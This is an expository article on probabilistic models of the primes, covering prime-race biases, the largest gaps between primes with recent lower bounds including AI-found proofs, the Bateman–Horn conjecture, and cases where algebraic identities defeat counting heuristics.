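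To calculate the distribution of the lead, Rubinstein and Sarnak also assumed what they call the Grand Simplicity Hypothesis. It states that the heights γ of the zeros, taken over all the Dirichlet L-functions involved, satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients unless every coefficient is zero. The waves then behave like clock hands moving at unrelated speeds. In the long run, every combination of positions occurs as often as it would if each hand pointed in an independent random direction. Rubinstein and Sarnak could therefore compute the distribution from thousands of known zeros.

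This assumption has been neither proved nor disproved. It implies that no zero is repeated, and even that is only partly proved for the zeta function. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros...*, showed that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. An internal research version of Claude had found the first proof of this shortly before. Rubinstein and Sarnak admitted that the numerical evidence for their hypothesis was modest, and their main reason for believing it was that nobody has any reason to expect relations between the zeros. The 99.59 per cent figure therefore also depends on assuming independence, though this assumption is more plausible than Cramér's.

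Other remainders show the same bias. Squares of primes above 5 end in 1 or 9, so 99.54 per cent of the time, primes ending in 3 or 7 outnumber those ending in 1 or 9. For larger divisors the waves grow relative to the offset, and the bias gradually disappears. The corresponding figure for division by 13 is 94.43 per cent.

### Why Li(x) is usually too high

Li(x) is above the true count in every entry of the opening table, again because of prime squares. Apart from the waves, Li(x) estimates the number of primes plus half the number of prime squares, with smaller shares for higher powers. It should therefore exceed π(x) by about half the number of primes up to √x. At 10^18, this is half of 50,847,534, or 25.4 million. The actual difference is 21.9 million, which is lower by 3.5 million, well within the waves' typical size of 5.2 million. Once we allow for the squares, the unpredictable part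 of the count is about a thirtieth of what the Cramér model gives.

In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) − Li(x) changes sign infinitely often, as does the difference between the counts of primes that leave remainders 1 and 3 on division by 4. He also showed that the waves from the zeta function's zeros sometimes line up well enough for the weighted error to reach a constant times √x · log log log x, in both directions. The triple logarithm grows without limit, but it is only about 1.9 when x is 10^316. Cramér's bound on the average error still holds because such alignments are rare.

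How rare this is depends on the lowest zeros. In general, zeros close to the real line (those with small γ) weaken a bias because they produce large waves (Fiorilli 2014). The zeta function's lowest zero is unusually high. The table's third column gives the typical size of the waves as a share of the offset from prime squares.

| Usual leader | Lowest zero, γ | Typical size of the waves | Share of the time ahead |
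|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 3 over 1, dividing by 4 | 6.02 | 0.39 | 99.59 per cent |
| Remainder 2 over 1, dividing by 3 | 8.04 | 0.34 | 99.90 per cent |
| Li(x) over π(x) | 14.13 | 0.21 | 99.999973 per cent |

For remainders on division by 3, Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found the first reversal in 1978, at 608,981,813,029. For π(x) to overtake Li(x), the waves must reach almost five times their typical size, which by Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure happens about one four-millionth of the time. plusbeauxjours' fact-checking page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* cites Jan Büthe's work showing that Li(x) stays ahead up to 10^19, and Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen's proof that a reversal occurs near 1.4 × 10^316.

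Even these extreme errors are probably small compared with those the model predicts. Montgomery has conjectured that the weighted error never exceeds a constant times √x(log log log x)². Pintz points out that if this is true, the true error is below the model's typical error of √(x log x) for every sufficiently large x.

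## How large can gaps between primes get, and do repaired models agree?

Near a large number x, neighbouring primes are log x apart on average, but some gaps are many times longer. The next prime after 1,693,182,318,746,371 is 1,132 away, 32 times the average distance there. The Cramér model predicts that G(x), the largest gap between neighbouring primes up to x, is about (log x)^2. Removing the multiples of small primes before choosing the random set raises this prediction by at least 12 per cent, even though the set's overall density stays the same.

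### The Cramér model's prediction

An interval of length h = b(log x)^2 has probability about x^(−b) of containing no member of the random set, so the expected number of empty intervals among x starting points is about x^(1−b). This number falls to 1 at b = 1, which suggests a largest gap of about (log x)^2.

In Cramér's model, the largest gap up to x is asymptotically equal to (log x)^2 with probability one. The proof uses intervals of length h = b(log x)^2 between x and 2x, where x is a power of 2. Each interval is empty with probability about x^(−b), so the expected number of empty intervals is about x^(1−b). If b is above 1, these expected numbers have a finite sum over all powers of 2, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many of the intervals are empty. If b is below 1, we can split the range from x to 2x into about x/h disjoint blocks, which are empty independently of one another.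 The probability that none is empty is about e^(−x^(1−b)/h). These probabilities also have a finite sum, so every range far enough out contains an empty block.

Cramér proved slightly less. He showed that in his model gaps close to (log x)^2 keep occurring and that gaps longer by any fixed percentage eventually stop, but he did not show how far apart the long gaps can be. Banks and colleagues say nobody seems to have stated the full result before them.

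"Cramér's conjecture" can refer to more than one claim about the primes. The weaker conjecture is that G(x) is at most some constant times (log x)^2. The stronger one, which Daniel Shanks proposed using a random model very similar to Cramér's, is that G(x)/(log x)^2 tends to 1. Most doubts about Cramér's prediction concern only the stronger conjecture.

### The Granville model

Granville repaired the model by removing the multiples of small primes before making random choices. His construction treats the numbers from x to 2x together, where x is a power of two.

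1. Choose a bound A slightly smaller than log x. It must grow more slowly than log x, but faster than (log x)^c for every fixed c below 1.
2. Let Q be the product of all primes up to A, and discard every number that shares a factor with Q.
3. Put each remaining number n in the random set with probability (Q/φ(Q))/log n, independently of the others. Here φ(Q)/Q is the share of numbers coprime to Q, so dividing by it makes up for the discarded numbers.

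For example, if A is 7, then Q is 210 and 48 numbers in every 210 remain. Each remaining number's probability goes up by a factor of 210/48, or 4.375, which near 10^8 raises it from 0.054 to 0.24.

The total count still agrees with the prime number theorem. Two consecutive numbers can no longer both belong to the set, and twin primes and other patterns appear with the frequency that the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts. Banks and colleagues note that the model also reproduces the irregular counts in short intervals that Maier's theorem describes.

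The largest gaps change because of intervals that start at a multiple of Q. Let y be the length of such an interval, with y close to (log x)^2, so that A is close to √y. This is the case λ = 2 of Maier's argument. The interval contains only about y/log y candidates, while an average interval of the same length contains about

2e^(−γ) · y/log y ≈ 1.123 · y/log y

The intervals after multiples of Q therefore have 11 per cent fewer candidates than average. Their expected number of members is also 11 per cent lower, at 0.891y/log x, so each is empty with probability about e^(−0.891y/log x).

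Such intervals are rare, because only one starting point in Q is a multiple of Q. But A grows more slowly than log x, so Q grows more slowly than any fixed power of x, and there are still more than x^0.99 multiples of Q up to x once x is large enough. The expected number of empty intervals among them falls to 1 only when 0.891y/log x is about log x. Solving for y gives

y ≈ 2e^(−γ) · (log x)^2 ≈ 1.123(log x)^2

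Granville's model therefore has gaps at least this long, with probability one. If the primes behave the same way, the stronger Cramér conjecture is false, though the weaker one may still be true. The constant is only a lower bound because some other starting point might leave fewer candidates.

The argument also requires A to stay well below log x. If A were half of log x, Q would be about √x, and only about √x starting points would be multiples of Q. Having so few starting points would lower the chance of finding a long gap more than the shortage of candidates raises it.

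### The random sieve model

In Granville's model, only the primes up to A affect which patterns can occur. The random sieve model uses much larger primes as well.

For each prime p, independently choose one of the p residue classes at random. For p = 2, this means removing either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. A number n belongs to the random set if it lies outside the chosen class for every prime up to about n^0.56. The actual primes are the numbers n > 1 that are not multiples of any prime up to n^0.5.

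The exponent 0.56 is e^(−γ). Removing an independently chosen residue class for each prime up to √n would leave a density of 1.123/log n, which is 12 per cent too high, as Mertens's theorem shows. Extending the removal to primes up to n^0.56 lowers the density to 1/log n. Near 10^8, this raises the cutoff from 10,000 to about 31,000.

Because the same random classes apply to every number, the choices for different numbers are no longer independent. If a pattern occupies ν(p) residue classes modulo p, all its members avoid the chosen class with probability 1 − ν(p)/p, a factor that also appears in the singular series. Banks and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the pattern counts agree with the Hardy–Littlewood formula. For patterns of up to √(log x) numbers in a suitably short range, the error is little more than √x. Granville's model has a relative error of order 1/log x in general,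 because it omits the effect of primes above A.

### How few candidates can remain?

The largest gap in either repaired model depends on how few candidates an interval can contain. Suppose we start with the whole numbers from 0 to y and remove one residue class modulo each prime up to √(y/log y). We write W_y for the smallest number that can remain, over all choices of classes.

When y is near (log x)^2, the primes involved are slightly smaller than log x, and their product is smaller than any fixed power of x. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the best combination of classes recurs once in every stretch of that length, so it occurs at nearly x starting points on a logarithmic scale. Each remaining number then belongs to the random set with probability about (e^γ/2) · log y/log x. The expected number of empty intervals falls to 1 when

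W_y · log y ≈ 2e^(−γ) · (log x)^2

Let g(u) be the largest y for which W_y · log y is at most u. Banks and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the largest gap up to x in the random sieve model lies between g((1.123 − ε)(log x)^2) and g((1.123 + ε)(log x)^2) for every fixed ε > 0 and all large x. The same bounds hold in Granville's model, where the proof is much shorter because the choices are independent.

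So the two repaired models agree, but their answer depends on W_y, which nobody knows how to calculate. Removing the multiples of every prime, as in Granville's argument, leaves about y/log y numbers. If no other choice leaves noticeably fewer, g(u) is asymptotically equal to u, and the largest gap is about 1.123(log x)^2. Number theorists have long conjectured that no other choice does, but Banks and colleagues list finding even a heuristic reason for this as an open problem.

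The best proved lower bound for W_y is about 4y · log log y/(log y)^2, which is smaller than y/log y by a factor that grows without limit. Without the conjecture, we know only that the largest gap in these models is between about

1.123(log x)^2 and 1.123(log x)^2 · log log x/(2 log log log x)

The extra factor in the upper limit grows extremely slowly and is only 1.6 at x = 10^100, although the bounds apply only when x is large enough. If the upper limit were close to the truth, even the weaker Cramér conjecture would fail for the random sets.

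Until recently, Siegel zeros were a possible cause of such a failure. Banks and colleagues proved that if infinitely many existed, W_y would sometimes be far smaller than y/log y, and the largest gap in the random sieve model would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of (log x)^2. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis rules out these zeros, but W_y could still be small for some other reason.

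| Random set | Hardy–Littlewood conjecture | Largest gap up to x | If W_y is about y/log y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér model | Fails, because the singular series is missing | (log x)^2 | (log x)^2 |
| Granville model | Holds, with relative error of order 1/log x | g(1.123(log x)^2) | 1.123(log x)^2 |
| Random sieve model | Holds, with error little above √x for small patterns | g(1.123(log x)^2) | 1.123(log x)^2 |

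The entries with g allow for an arbitrarily small change in the constant 1.123.

Large gaps also follow from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture without any random model. Banks and colleagues assume that the conjecture's formula has error at most x^(1−c), for a fixed c > 0, for all patterns of length up to (log x)^2 with at most about (c/2) · log x/log log x members. Any set that satisfies this assumption has gaps of at least a constant times (log x)^2/log log x. They can remove the log log x by assuming an averaged version instead, but that version involves patterns with more than log x members, and they call it more speculative.

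### What the tables of gaps show

Computer searches have found the largest gaps between consecutive primes up to 4 × 10^18 and beyond. Among these record gaps, the gap of 1,132 mentioned near the start of this section has the highest ratio to (log x)^2, apart from gaps after a few very small primes. *Frangible prime gaps* (2026) gives another large gap, of 1,220. The limits for complete ranges come from a Lean community chat archive (2026), where one participant cites 1,676 as the limit for all gaps between primes below 6.8 × 10^19.

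| Gap | Where | (log x)^2 | Ratio of gap to (log x)^2 | 1.123(log x)^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,132 | After 1,693,182,318,746,371 | 1,230 | 0.921 | 1,381 |
| 1,220 | After 80,873,624,627,234,849 | 1,516 | 0.805 | 1,702 |
| 1,476 | Largest up to 4 × 10^18 | 1,835 | 0.805 | 2,060 |
| 1,676 | Largest below 6.8 × 10^19 | 2,085 | 0.804 | 2,342 |

Every ratio is below 1. According to Kourbatov, the only primes p up to 4 × 10^18 with a following gap longer than (log p)^2 are 2, 3 and 7. The constants 1 and 1.123 describe a limit, and numbers of this size are far from it, so we can't conclude from this data that 1 is the better constant or that both are too high.

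Even in the Cramér model, where the limit is known to be 1, the ratio starts well below 1. Kourbatov worked out how the largest gap varies from one random set to another. Its most likely value is close to (x/li(x)) · log li(x), with a standard deviation of about 1.28x/li(x). For x near 1.7 × 10^15, this gives 1,073 with a standard deviation of 44. The typical ratio is therefore about 0.87, and the true largest gap of 1,132 is slightly above the model's most likely value. At 10^100, the typical ratio is still only 0.97.

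Further out, the largest gaps between primes are smaller than the model predicts. Up to 4 × 10^18, Kourbatov's formula gives a most likely largest gap of about 1,635, with a standard deviation of 54, but the actual largest gap is 1,476. The Cramér model predicts about 37 gaps longer than that in this range, and the primes have none. Banks and colleagues say that numerical calculations strongly support a similar formula by Cadwell, (log x)(log x − log log x). At 4 × 10^18 it gives 1,674, which is 13 per cent too high.

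Divisibility by small primes can explain the shortfall. Near 4 × 10^18, an interval of 1,476 numbers contains on average 214 with no prime factor up to 41. Each of these is prime with probability about 0.161, whereas the Cramér model gives every number in the interval a probability of about 0.023. Both methods predict 34.5 primes on average, but they give different probabilities that the interval contains none. That probability is 0.839^214, or about e^(−37.6), if only the 214 candidates can be prime, and 0.977^1476, or about e^(−34.9), in the Cramér model. Accounting for small primes therefore makes an empty interval about 15 times less likely, and the expected number of gaps longer than 1,476 falls from 37 to about 3.

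At this size, removing multiples of small primes makes the largest gaps shorter, although in the limit it makes them longer. The shortening lowers the ratio by an amount of order log log x/log x, which tends to zero. The lengthening comes from a shortage of candidates after multiples of a primorial, which has not yet appeared at this size. After a multiple of the product of the primes up to 41, the next 1,681 numbers include 251 with no prime factor up to 41, which is more than the average of 244. By the earlier calculation for Maier's theorem, the shortage is 3 per cent for numbers of about 416 digits and 5 per cent for numbers of about 4,300 digits. We cannot tell from tables of gaps between primes of up to 20 digits whether it eventually reaches 11 per cent.

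### The proved upper bound

Cramér showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies

G(x) ≤ C · √x · log x

for some constant C. The hypothesis keeps the count of primes close to its expected value, so an interval much longer than the possible error must contain a prime. Since Alpöge's proof in November 2026, this bound no longer depends on an assumption. It improves on the exponent of 0.525 that Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz had proved without the hypothesis.

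The bound is still far above the prediction. At x = 10^18, √x · log x is about 41 billion, while no prime gap up to that point exceeds 1,476.

### Proved lower bounds

To prove that long gaps exist, mathematicians construct long runs of composite numbers. For example, every number from 114 to 126 is a multiple of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, which leaves a gap between the primes 113 and 127. Adding 2,310, the product of those five primes, to each number gives another run of 13 composites, from 2,424 to 2,436. Starting just after a multiple of 2,310 is less efficient, because only 11 consecutive numbers there, such as 2,312 to 2,322, are each divisible by at least one of the five primes.

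In general, one chooses a residue class for each prime up to z so that the classes together cover as long an interval as possible. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a run of composites of that length. The product of the primes up to z is about e^z, so a run below X can use the primes up to nearly log X. Henryk Iwaniec proved that one class for each prime up to z can cover at most a constant times z² consecutive numbers. Such coverings therefore cannot give gaps longer than order (log X)^2, and all known coverings are much shorter.

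Paul Erdős and Robert Rankin developed the classical construction in the 1930s. They chose residue classes for most of the primes so that few numbers were left uncovered, then used each of the remaining, largest primes to cover one leftover number. No one improved the order of Rankin's 1938 bound for 76 years, and Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that its constant could be made arbitrarily large.

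In 2014, James Maynard found such a proof, and Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao independently found another. Both proofs used each reserve prime to cover many leftover primes at once. The five then combined their methods in *Long gaps between primes* (Ford, Green and colleagues, 2017), which set the record that stood until 2026.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in August 2026 with a method called the tilted sieve. Freiberg (2026), in *A Tyro's Approach to the Tilted Sieve*, explains the central idea in elementary terms. Earlier constructions were designed to remove nearly all leftover composite numbers. The tilted sieve leaves more of them, but in a form that makes them easy to cover in groups. For each prime p in a middle range, it chooses a class at random, with a bias towards the multiples of p. The bias makes multiples of p less likely than other numbers to remain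 uncovered, by a factor of p^(−τ), with the same τ for every prime. If n is a product of different primes from this range, these factors multiply to n^(−τ), so its chance of remaining uncovered depends only on its size. The chance that several such numbers all remain uncovered can also be controlled, which makes it possible to choose, for each reserve prime, a class that covers a whole group of leftover composites. Freiberg shows that this idea beats Rankin's bound by a factor that grows without limit, even without the 2014 methods for leftover primes.

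GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, then proved a stronger bound by a different method. The proof in OpenAI's *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes* starts with a fairly classical covering of an interval by the primes up to z. Shifting the interval by any multiple of their product keeps every covered number composite. The new step is to show that at least one of the first e^z shifts also gives every uncovered number a prime factor larger than z. The classical method could handle at most about z/log z uncovered numbers, because it had to reserve a prime for each. Astra's method can handle a small fixed multiple of z, which improves Rankin's bound by a factor of log z, or about log log X. A complete Lean proof accompanies the paper.

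In the table, L₁ is log X, L₂ is log L₁, L₃ is log L₂ and L₄ is log L₃. Each bound is a constant times the average gap, L₁, times the factor shown. The last column gives the value of that factor when X has a million digits.

| Lower bound for G(X) | Factor multiplying the average gap | Value at a million digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rankin, 1938 | L₂L₄/L₃² | 2.0 |
| Ford and colleagues | L₂L₄/L₃ | 5.4 |
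| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | L₂/L₄ | 14.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | L₂²L₄/L₃² | 29.4 |
| Size predicted by the Cramér model | L₁ | 2.3 million |

Astra's bound appears to be the strongest proved as of early December 2026. It is still closer to the average gap than to (log X)^2. None of these proofs can be used to decide between a constant of 1 and one of 1.123.

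## When does an algebraic identity defeat a counting argument?

The corrections for twin primes and for short intervals come from remainders on division by small primes. The singular series only multiplies the estimate for twin primes by a constant, so the predicted number of pairs is still infinite. But an algebraic identity can mean that there is only one prime or solution, or none, even when the predicted number is infinite.

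### The factorisation of n⁴ + 4

For n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the expression n⁴ + 4 gives 5, 20, 85, 260 and 629. A number of this size is prime with probability 1/log(n⁴ + 4), or about 1/(4 log n). The sum of these probabilities is about 19,700 for n up to a million and grows without limit, so the naive count predicts infinitely many primes. In fact 5 is the only one. Since n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)²,

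n⁴ + 4 = (n² − 2n + 2)(n² + 2n + 2)

The first factor is (n − 1)² + 1, which is above 1 whenever n is above 1.

To see whether remainders reveal the error, we need the singular series for polynomials. Paul Bateman and Roger Horn supplied it in 1962. Let f be a polynomial of degree d with whole-number coefficients and a positive leading coefficient. Suppose that f does not factor and that no prime divides all its values. The Bateman–Horn conjecture states that the number of n up to x for which f(n) is prime is asymptotically equal to

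(C(f)/d) · Li(x), where C(f) = ∏ (1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)

Here ν(p) is the number of residue classes n modulo p for which p divides f(n). The conjecture also covers several polynomials at once, and the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is the case where the polynomials are n + h₁, ..., n + h_k.

For n² + 1, ν(p) is 2 if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 0 if it leaves remainder 3. The product is about 1.3728. Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia report 34,900,213 primes of this form for n up to 10^9 in *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture* (2018). The estimate without the product is 25,424,617, and multiplying by the product reduces the error to below 0.01 per cent.

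Primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 never divide n⁴ + 4. Primes that leave remainder 1 divide it when n is in one of four residue classes, so each contributes a factor of (p − 4)/(p − 1), which is 1/4 for 5 and 3/4 for 13. The product over all primes up to 100 is 0.23. It falls to about 0.12 at 10,000 and 0.08 at a million, and tends to zero.

An algebraic identity defeats a counting argument whenever a polynomial factors. As Aletheia-Zomlefer and colleagues explain, a polynomial that does not factor has one root modulo p on average, so the product over primes converges to a positive number. A product of two such polynomials has two roots on average, so the partial products shrink in proportion to 1/log z, where z is the largest prime included. Their example is n² − 1, whose only prime value is 3. Its product over the first ten million odd primes is 0.039.

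Checking primes one by one shows that the naive count for n⁴ + 4 is wrong, but it does not lead to the right answer. If we stop the product at primes up to n, the estimate for n up to a million drops from 19,700 to about 1,700, and it still grows without limit. Some values, such as 85 = 5·17 and 629 = 17·37, are products of two primes of similar size. No prime up to n divides them, and only the identity shows that they are all composite.

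Ulam's spiral, which winds the whole numbers outwards on a square grid, shows both kinds of correction. One diagonal ray runs 7, 23, 47, 79, 119 and follows 4n² + 4n − 1, for which C(f) is about 3.7, so it is unusually rich in primes. A horizontal ray runs 10, 27, 52, 85, 126 and follows (4n + 1)(n + 1), so every number on it is composite.

### Powers of two, plus or minus one

Ekedahl gives two examples in which similar identities have different effects. A number near 2^m is prime with probability about 1/(m log 2). The sum of these probabilities for m up to M is about log M/log 2, which predicts infinitely many primes of each of the forms 2^m + 1 and 2^m − 1.

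If m has an odd factor k above 1, then 2^(m/k) + 1 divides 2^m + 1, so 2^m + 1 can be prime only when m is a power of 2. Summing the model's probabilities over only those exponents gives an expected 2/log 2, or about 2.9, primes instead of infinitely many. Mathematicians know of five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537).

If k divides m, then 2^k − 1 divides 2^m − 1, so 2^m − 1 can be prime only when m is prime. The sum of the model's probabilities over prime exponents up to M grows like (log log M)/log 2. It grows far more slowly than the sum over all exponents but still diverges, so the model still predicts infinitely many primes of this form.

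Ekedahl asks whether sieving could reveal this, and for 2^m + 1 it can. The prime 3 divides 2^m + 1 whenever m is odd, 5 divides it whenever m is twice an odd number, and 17 divides it whenever m is four times an odd number. The pattern continues, and each step removes half of the remaining exponents.

### A failure that no prime reveals

Polynomials over a finite field provide a case in which remainders look normal. Over the field of two elements, for example, every coefficient is 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Irreducible polynomials take the place of primes, and about one in N polynomials of degree N is irreducible.

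Richard Swan proved in 1962 that g⁸ + t³ is reducible for every polynomial g in t with coefficients in F₂. Bary-Soroker and Jarden (2012), in *On the Bateman-Horn Conjecture about Polynomial Rings*, cite this as a failure of the obvious polynomial analogue of the Bateman-Horn conjecture for integers. There are 2^d polynomials g of degree d, and g⁸ + t³ has degree 8d, so the naive count predicts about 2^d/(8d) irreducible values, or about 6,554 for degree 20 and 4.5 million for degree 30.

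The Bateman–Horn product does not lower this estimate. In this field (x + y)² = x² + y², so two different remainders modulo an irreducible polynomial never have the same square. Every remainder therefore has exactly one eighth root. This means each irreducible polynomial divides x⁸ + t³ for exactly one remainder x, which makes every factor in the product equal to 1.

The Möbius function explains this. For a polynomial h, μ(h) is 0 if h has a repeated irreducible factor. Otherwise, it is 1 if h has an even number of irreducible factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(h) = −1 when h is irreducible. Bateman–Horn estimates rely on the unstated assumption that the values 1 and −1 are equally common.

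Over a field with an odd number of elements, Pellet's formula gives

μ(h) = (−1)^(deg h) · χ(disc h)

where χ is 1 for non-zero squares in the field, −1 for non-squares and 0 for zero. The discriminant, disc h, generalises the b² − 4ac of quadratic equations. We can compute it from the values of the derivative h′ at the roots of h.

Now take h = g³ + t over the field of three elements. The derivative of g³ is 3g²g′, which is zero because 3 = 0 in this field, so h′ = 1 whatever g is. If g has degree d and leading coefficient a, then h has degree N = 3d and

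disc h = (−1)^(N(N−1)/2) · a^(N−2)

The other coefficients of g no longer appear. If d is a multiple of 4, the discriminant is 1, so h always has an even number of factors and is never irreducible. If d is 2 mod 4, the discriminant is −1, which is not a square here, so h always has an odd number of factors. If d is odd, the parity depends on a, and each parity occurs for half the choices of g.

| Degree of g | Number of polynomials g | Expected irreducible values of g³ + t | Actual number |
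|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 162 | 13.5 | 0 |

Swan's example needs a different test, because the field of two elements has no non-squares. The test uses a polynomial G with whole-number coefficients that are odd where those of g are 1 and even where they are 0. The derivative of G⁸ + t³ is 8G⁷G′ + 3t², which differs from 3t² only by multiples of 8. If g has constant term 1, the discriminant of G⁸ + t³ therefore leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. The Stickelberger–Swan criterion then implies that the number of factors of g⁸ + t³ has the same parity as the degree, 8d, so the number is even. If g has constant term 0, then t³ divides g⁸ + t³.

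Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross explained such failures in *Prime specialization in genus 0* (2008). For polynomials in which every exponent of x is a multiple of p, the prime that equals zero in the field, they proved that the average of the non-zero Möbius values repeats periodically as the degree of g increases. Their corrected conjecture multiplies the Bateman–Horn estimate by 1 minus this average. This multiplier is 0 when every value has an even number of irreducible factors, 2 when every value has an odd number, and 1 when the two balance. *A potential analogue of Schinzel's hypothesis for polynomials with coefficients in Fq[t]* (Bender and Wittenberg, 2005) reports that the corrected conjecture agrees well with numerical evidence. It also quotes counterexamples to the uncorrected estimate over every finite field, x^(4q) + t^b for suitable b, where q is the number of elements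 in the field. Swan's polynomial is the case q = 2, b = 3.

Such polynomials, called inseparable, have no counterpart over the whole numbers. For separable polynomials the derivative involves g′, so the discriminant varies much more with g. Sawin and Shusterman proved in *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture* (2020) that the Möbius values of any separable polynomial average to zero over large enough fields of odd size. They also proved the Bateman–Horn formula for quadratic polynomials, for example over fields of 3^15 or more elements when p = 3. Entin proved in *On the Bateman-Horn conjecture for polynomials over large finite fields* (2014) a version where the degree of g stays fixed and the field grows, which covers separable polynomials of any degree.

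Much less is known over the whole numbers. *Prime values of linear forms and a quadratic form* (2026) confirms that the conjecture for a single polynomial in one variable is still known only for linear polynomials. *The distribution of prime values of random polynomials* (2025) proves a form of it for almost all polynomials in a suitable random family, but the proof does not settle any particular polynomial. Nobody has even proved that the Möbius values of n² + 1 average to zero. A bias towards an even number of prime factors has therefore not been ruled out, though the close agreement up to 10^9 makes a large one very unlikely.

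### Fermat's equation for cubes

Identities can also link the solutions of an equation to one another. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n above 2. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use the theorem to test a standard counting argument.

Suppose that b is at most a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies above aⁿ and is at most 2aⁿ. This range contains aⁿ whole numbers, of which a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is about

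a · (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2)

For n = 2, every a contributes about 0.41, and solutions are indeed plentiful. For n = 4 the sum over a converges, and Christiano and colleagues put the probability of any solution at 2.8 per cent. They then revise this figure step by step:

- For a = 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. The probability falls to 2.3 per cent.
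- Any solution with a common factor comes from a smaller one, so only coprime a and b matter. It falls to 1.4 per cent.
- Fourth powers and numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are both commoner near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7 per cent.
- Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2 per cent.

These revisions change the size of the estimate, but a convergent sum stays convergent when we multiply it by 0.6 or 4/3.

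For n = 3 the terms are about 0.26/a, and their sum diverges very slowly. The count predicts about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If the count were right, the probability of finding none up to a million would be about 5 per cent, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

The independence assumption fails because one solution would produce others. Write A for a³ and B for b³. Then

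(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = 27AB(A + B)(A² + AB + B²)³

If a³ + b³ = c³, then AB(A + B) is (abc)³, so the right side is a cube and we have a new solution. (If a term on the left is negative, we move it to the other side.) The new numbers are roughly the ninth powers of the old ones. A solution with numbers near 10 would lead to one near 10^9, then one near 10^81, and so on.

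This shows only that any solutions would come in infinite families. Leonhard Euler used descent, which in effect applies the identity in reverse, to show that there are none.

1. Start with a solution that has no common factor. Exactly one of the three numbers is even. Allowing negative numbers, we can write it as x³ + y³ = z³ with z even.
2. Put x = p + q and y = p − q, which gives z³ = 2p(p² + 3q²).
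3. If p is not a multiple of 3, the factors 2p and p² + 3q² are coprime, so each must be a cube.
4. For p² + 3q² to be a cube, there must be whole numbers r and s with p = r(r − 3s)(r + 3s) and q = 3s(r² − s²).
5. Then 2r, r − 3s and r + 3s are coprime numbers whose product is the cube 2p, so each is a cube. Since (r − 3s) + (r + 3s) = 2r, they form a smaller solution.

The argument is similar when p is a multiple of 3. Repeating it would give smaller and smaller solutions forever, which is impossible for non-zero whole numbers.

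The naive count treats each new range of a as a fresh chance of a solution. Descent shows that a solution among large numbers requires one among much smaller numbers, so later ranges add no new chance, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

A counting argument can fail this way however large a number it predicts. The count for cubes predicted only three solutions up to a million, while the count for Swan's polynomial grows exponentially, yet both are equally wrong. A correction can reverse the answer only if it grows without limit, as it does for n⁴ + 4, or applies to every case at once, as the parity rule and descent do.

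### Euler's conjecture for fourth powers

Euler conjectured that a kth power is never the sum of fewer than k positive kth powers, apart from the trivial case of a single power. For k = 3 this is Fermat's theorem for cubes. For larger k, the naive count suggests that the conjecture is false. Bases up to D give on the order of D^(k−1) sums of k − 1 kth powers, spread over on the order of D^k numbers. The expected number of ways to write d^k as such a sum is therefore a constant divided by d, and the total over all d up to D grows like log D. The count thus predicts infinitely many solutions for every k, but very sparse ones.

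For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the constant is about 0.10 before any correction for remainders, which gives 1.4 solutions with d up to a million. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture for fourth powers in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample in the same year:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Apart from its double, this is the only solution up to a million.

Here too, some solutions generate others. Elkies used an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be combined to make new points, to obtain infinitely many solutions from one known solution. Being able to generate solutions from others does not determine whether an equation has any, because the process needs a first solution, which exists for fourth powers but not for cubes.

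For fifth powers, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin had already found the counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ by computer in 1966. The conjecture remains open for k = 6 and above. Searches up to 730,000 have found no five sixth powers that add up to a sixth power, but the naive count predicts only about 0.07 solutions in that range, so the lack of solutions is hardly evidence for Euler's conjecture.

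## How can a false independence assumption be noticed?

The Cramér model gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. It also gives probability 1 to the false claim that n and n + 1 are both prime infinitely often, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two claims. As Christiano and colleagues explain, such probabilities account only for chance, not for the risk that two events are linked in a way nobody has noticed. Evidence of such a link has to come from outside the calculation.

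### Two derivations that disagree

If we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, checking the primes up to √x gives the primes near x a density of 1.123/log x. Checking all smaller primes is an equally exact test of primality, but under the same assumption it gives 0.561/log x. These estimates contradict each other, so we can tell that the assumption is false without counting any primes.

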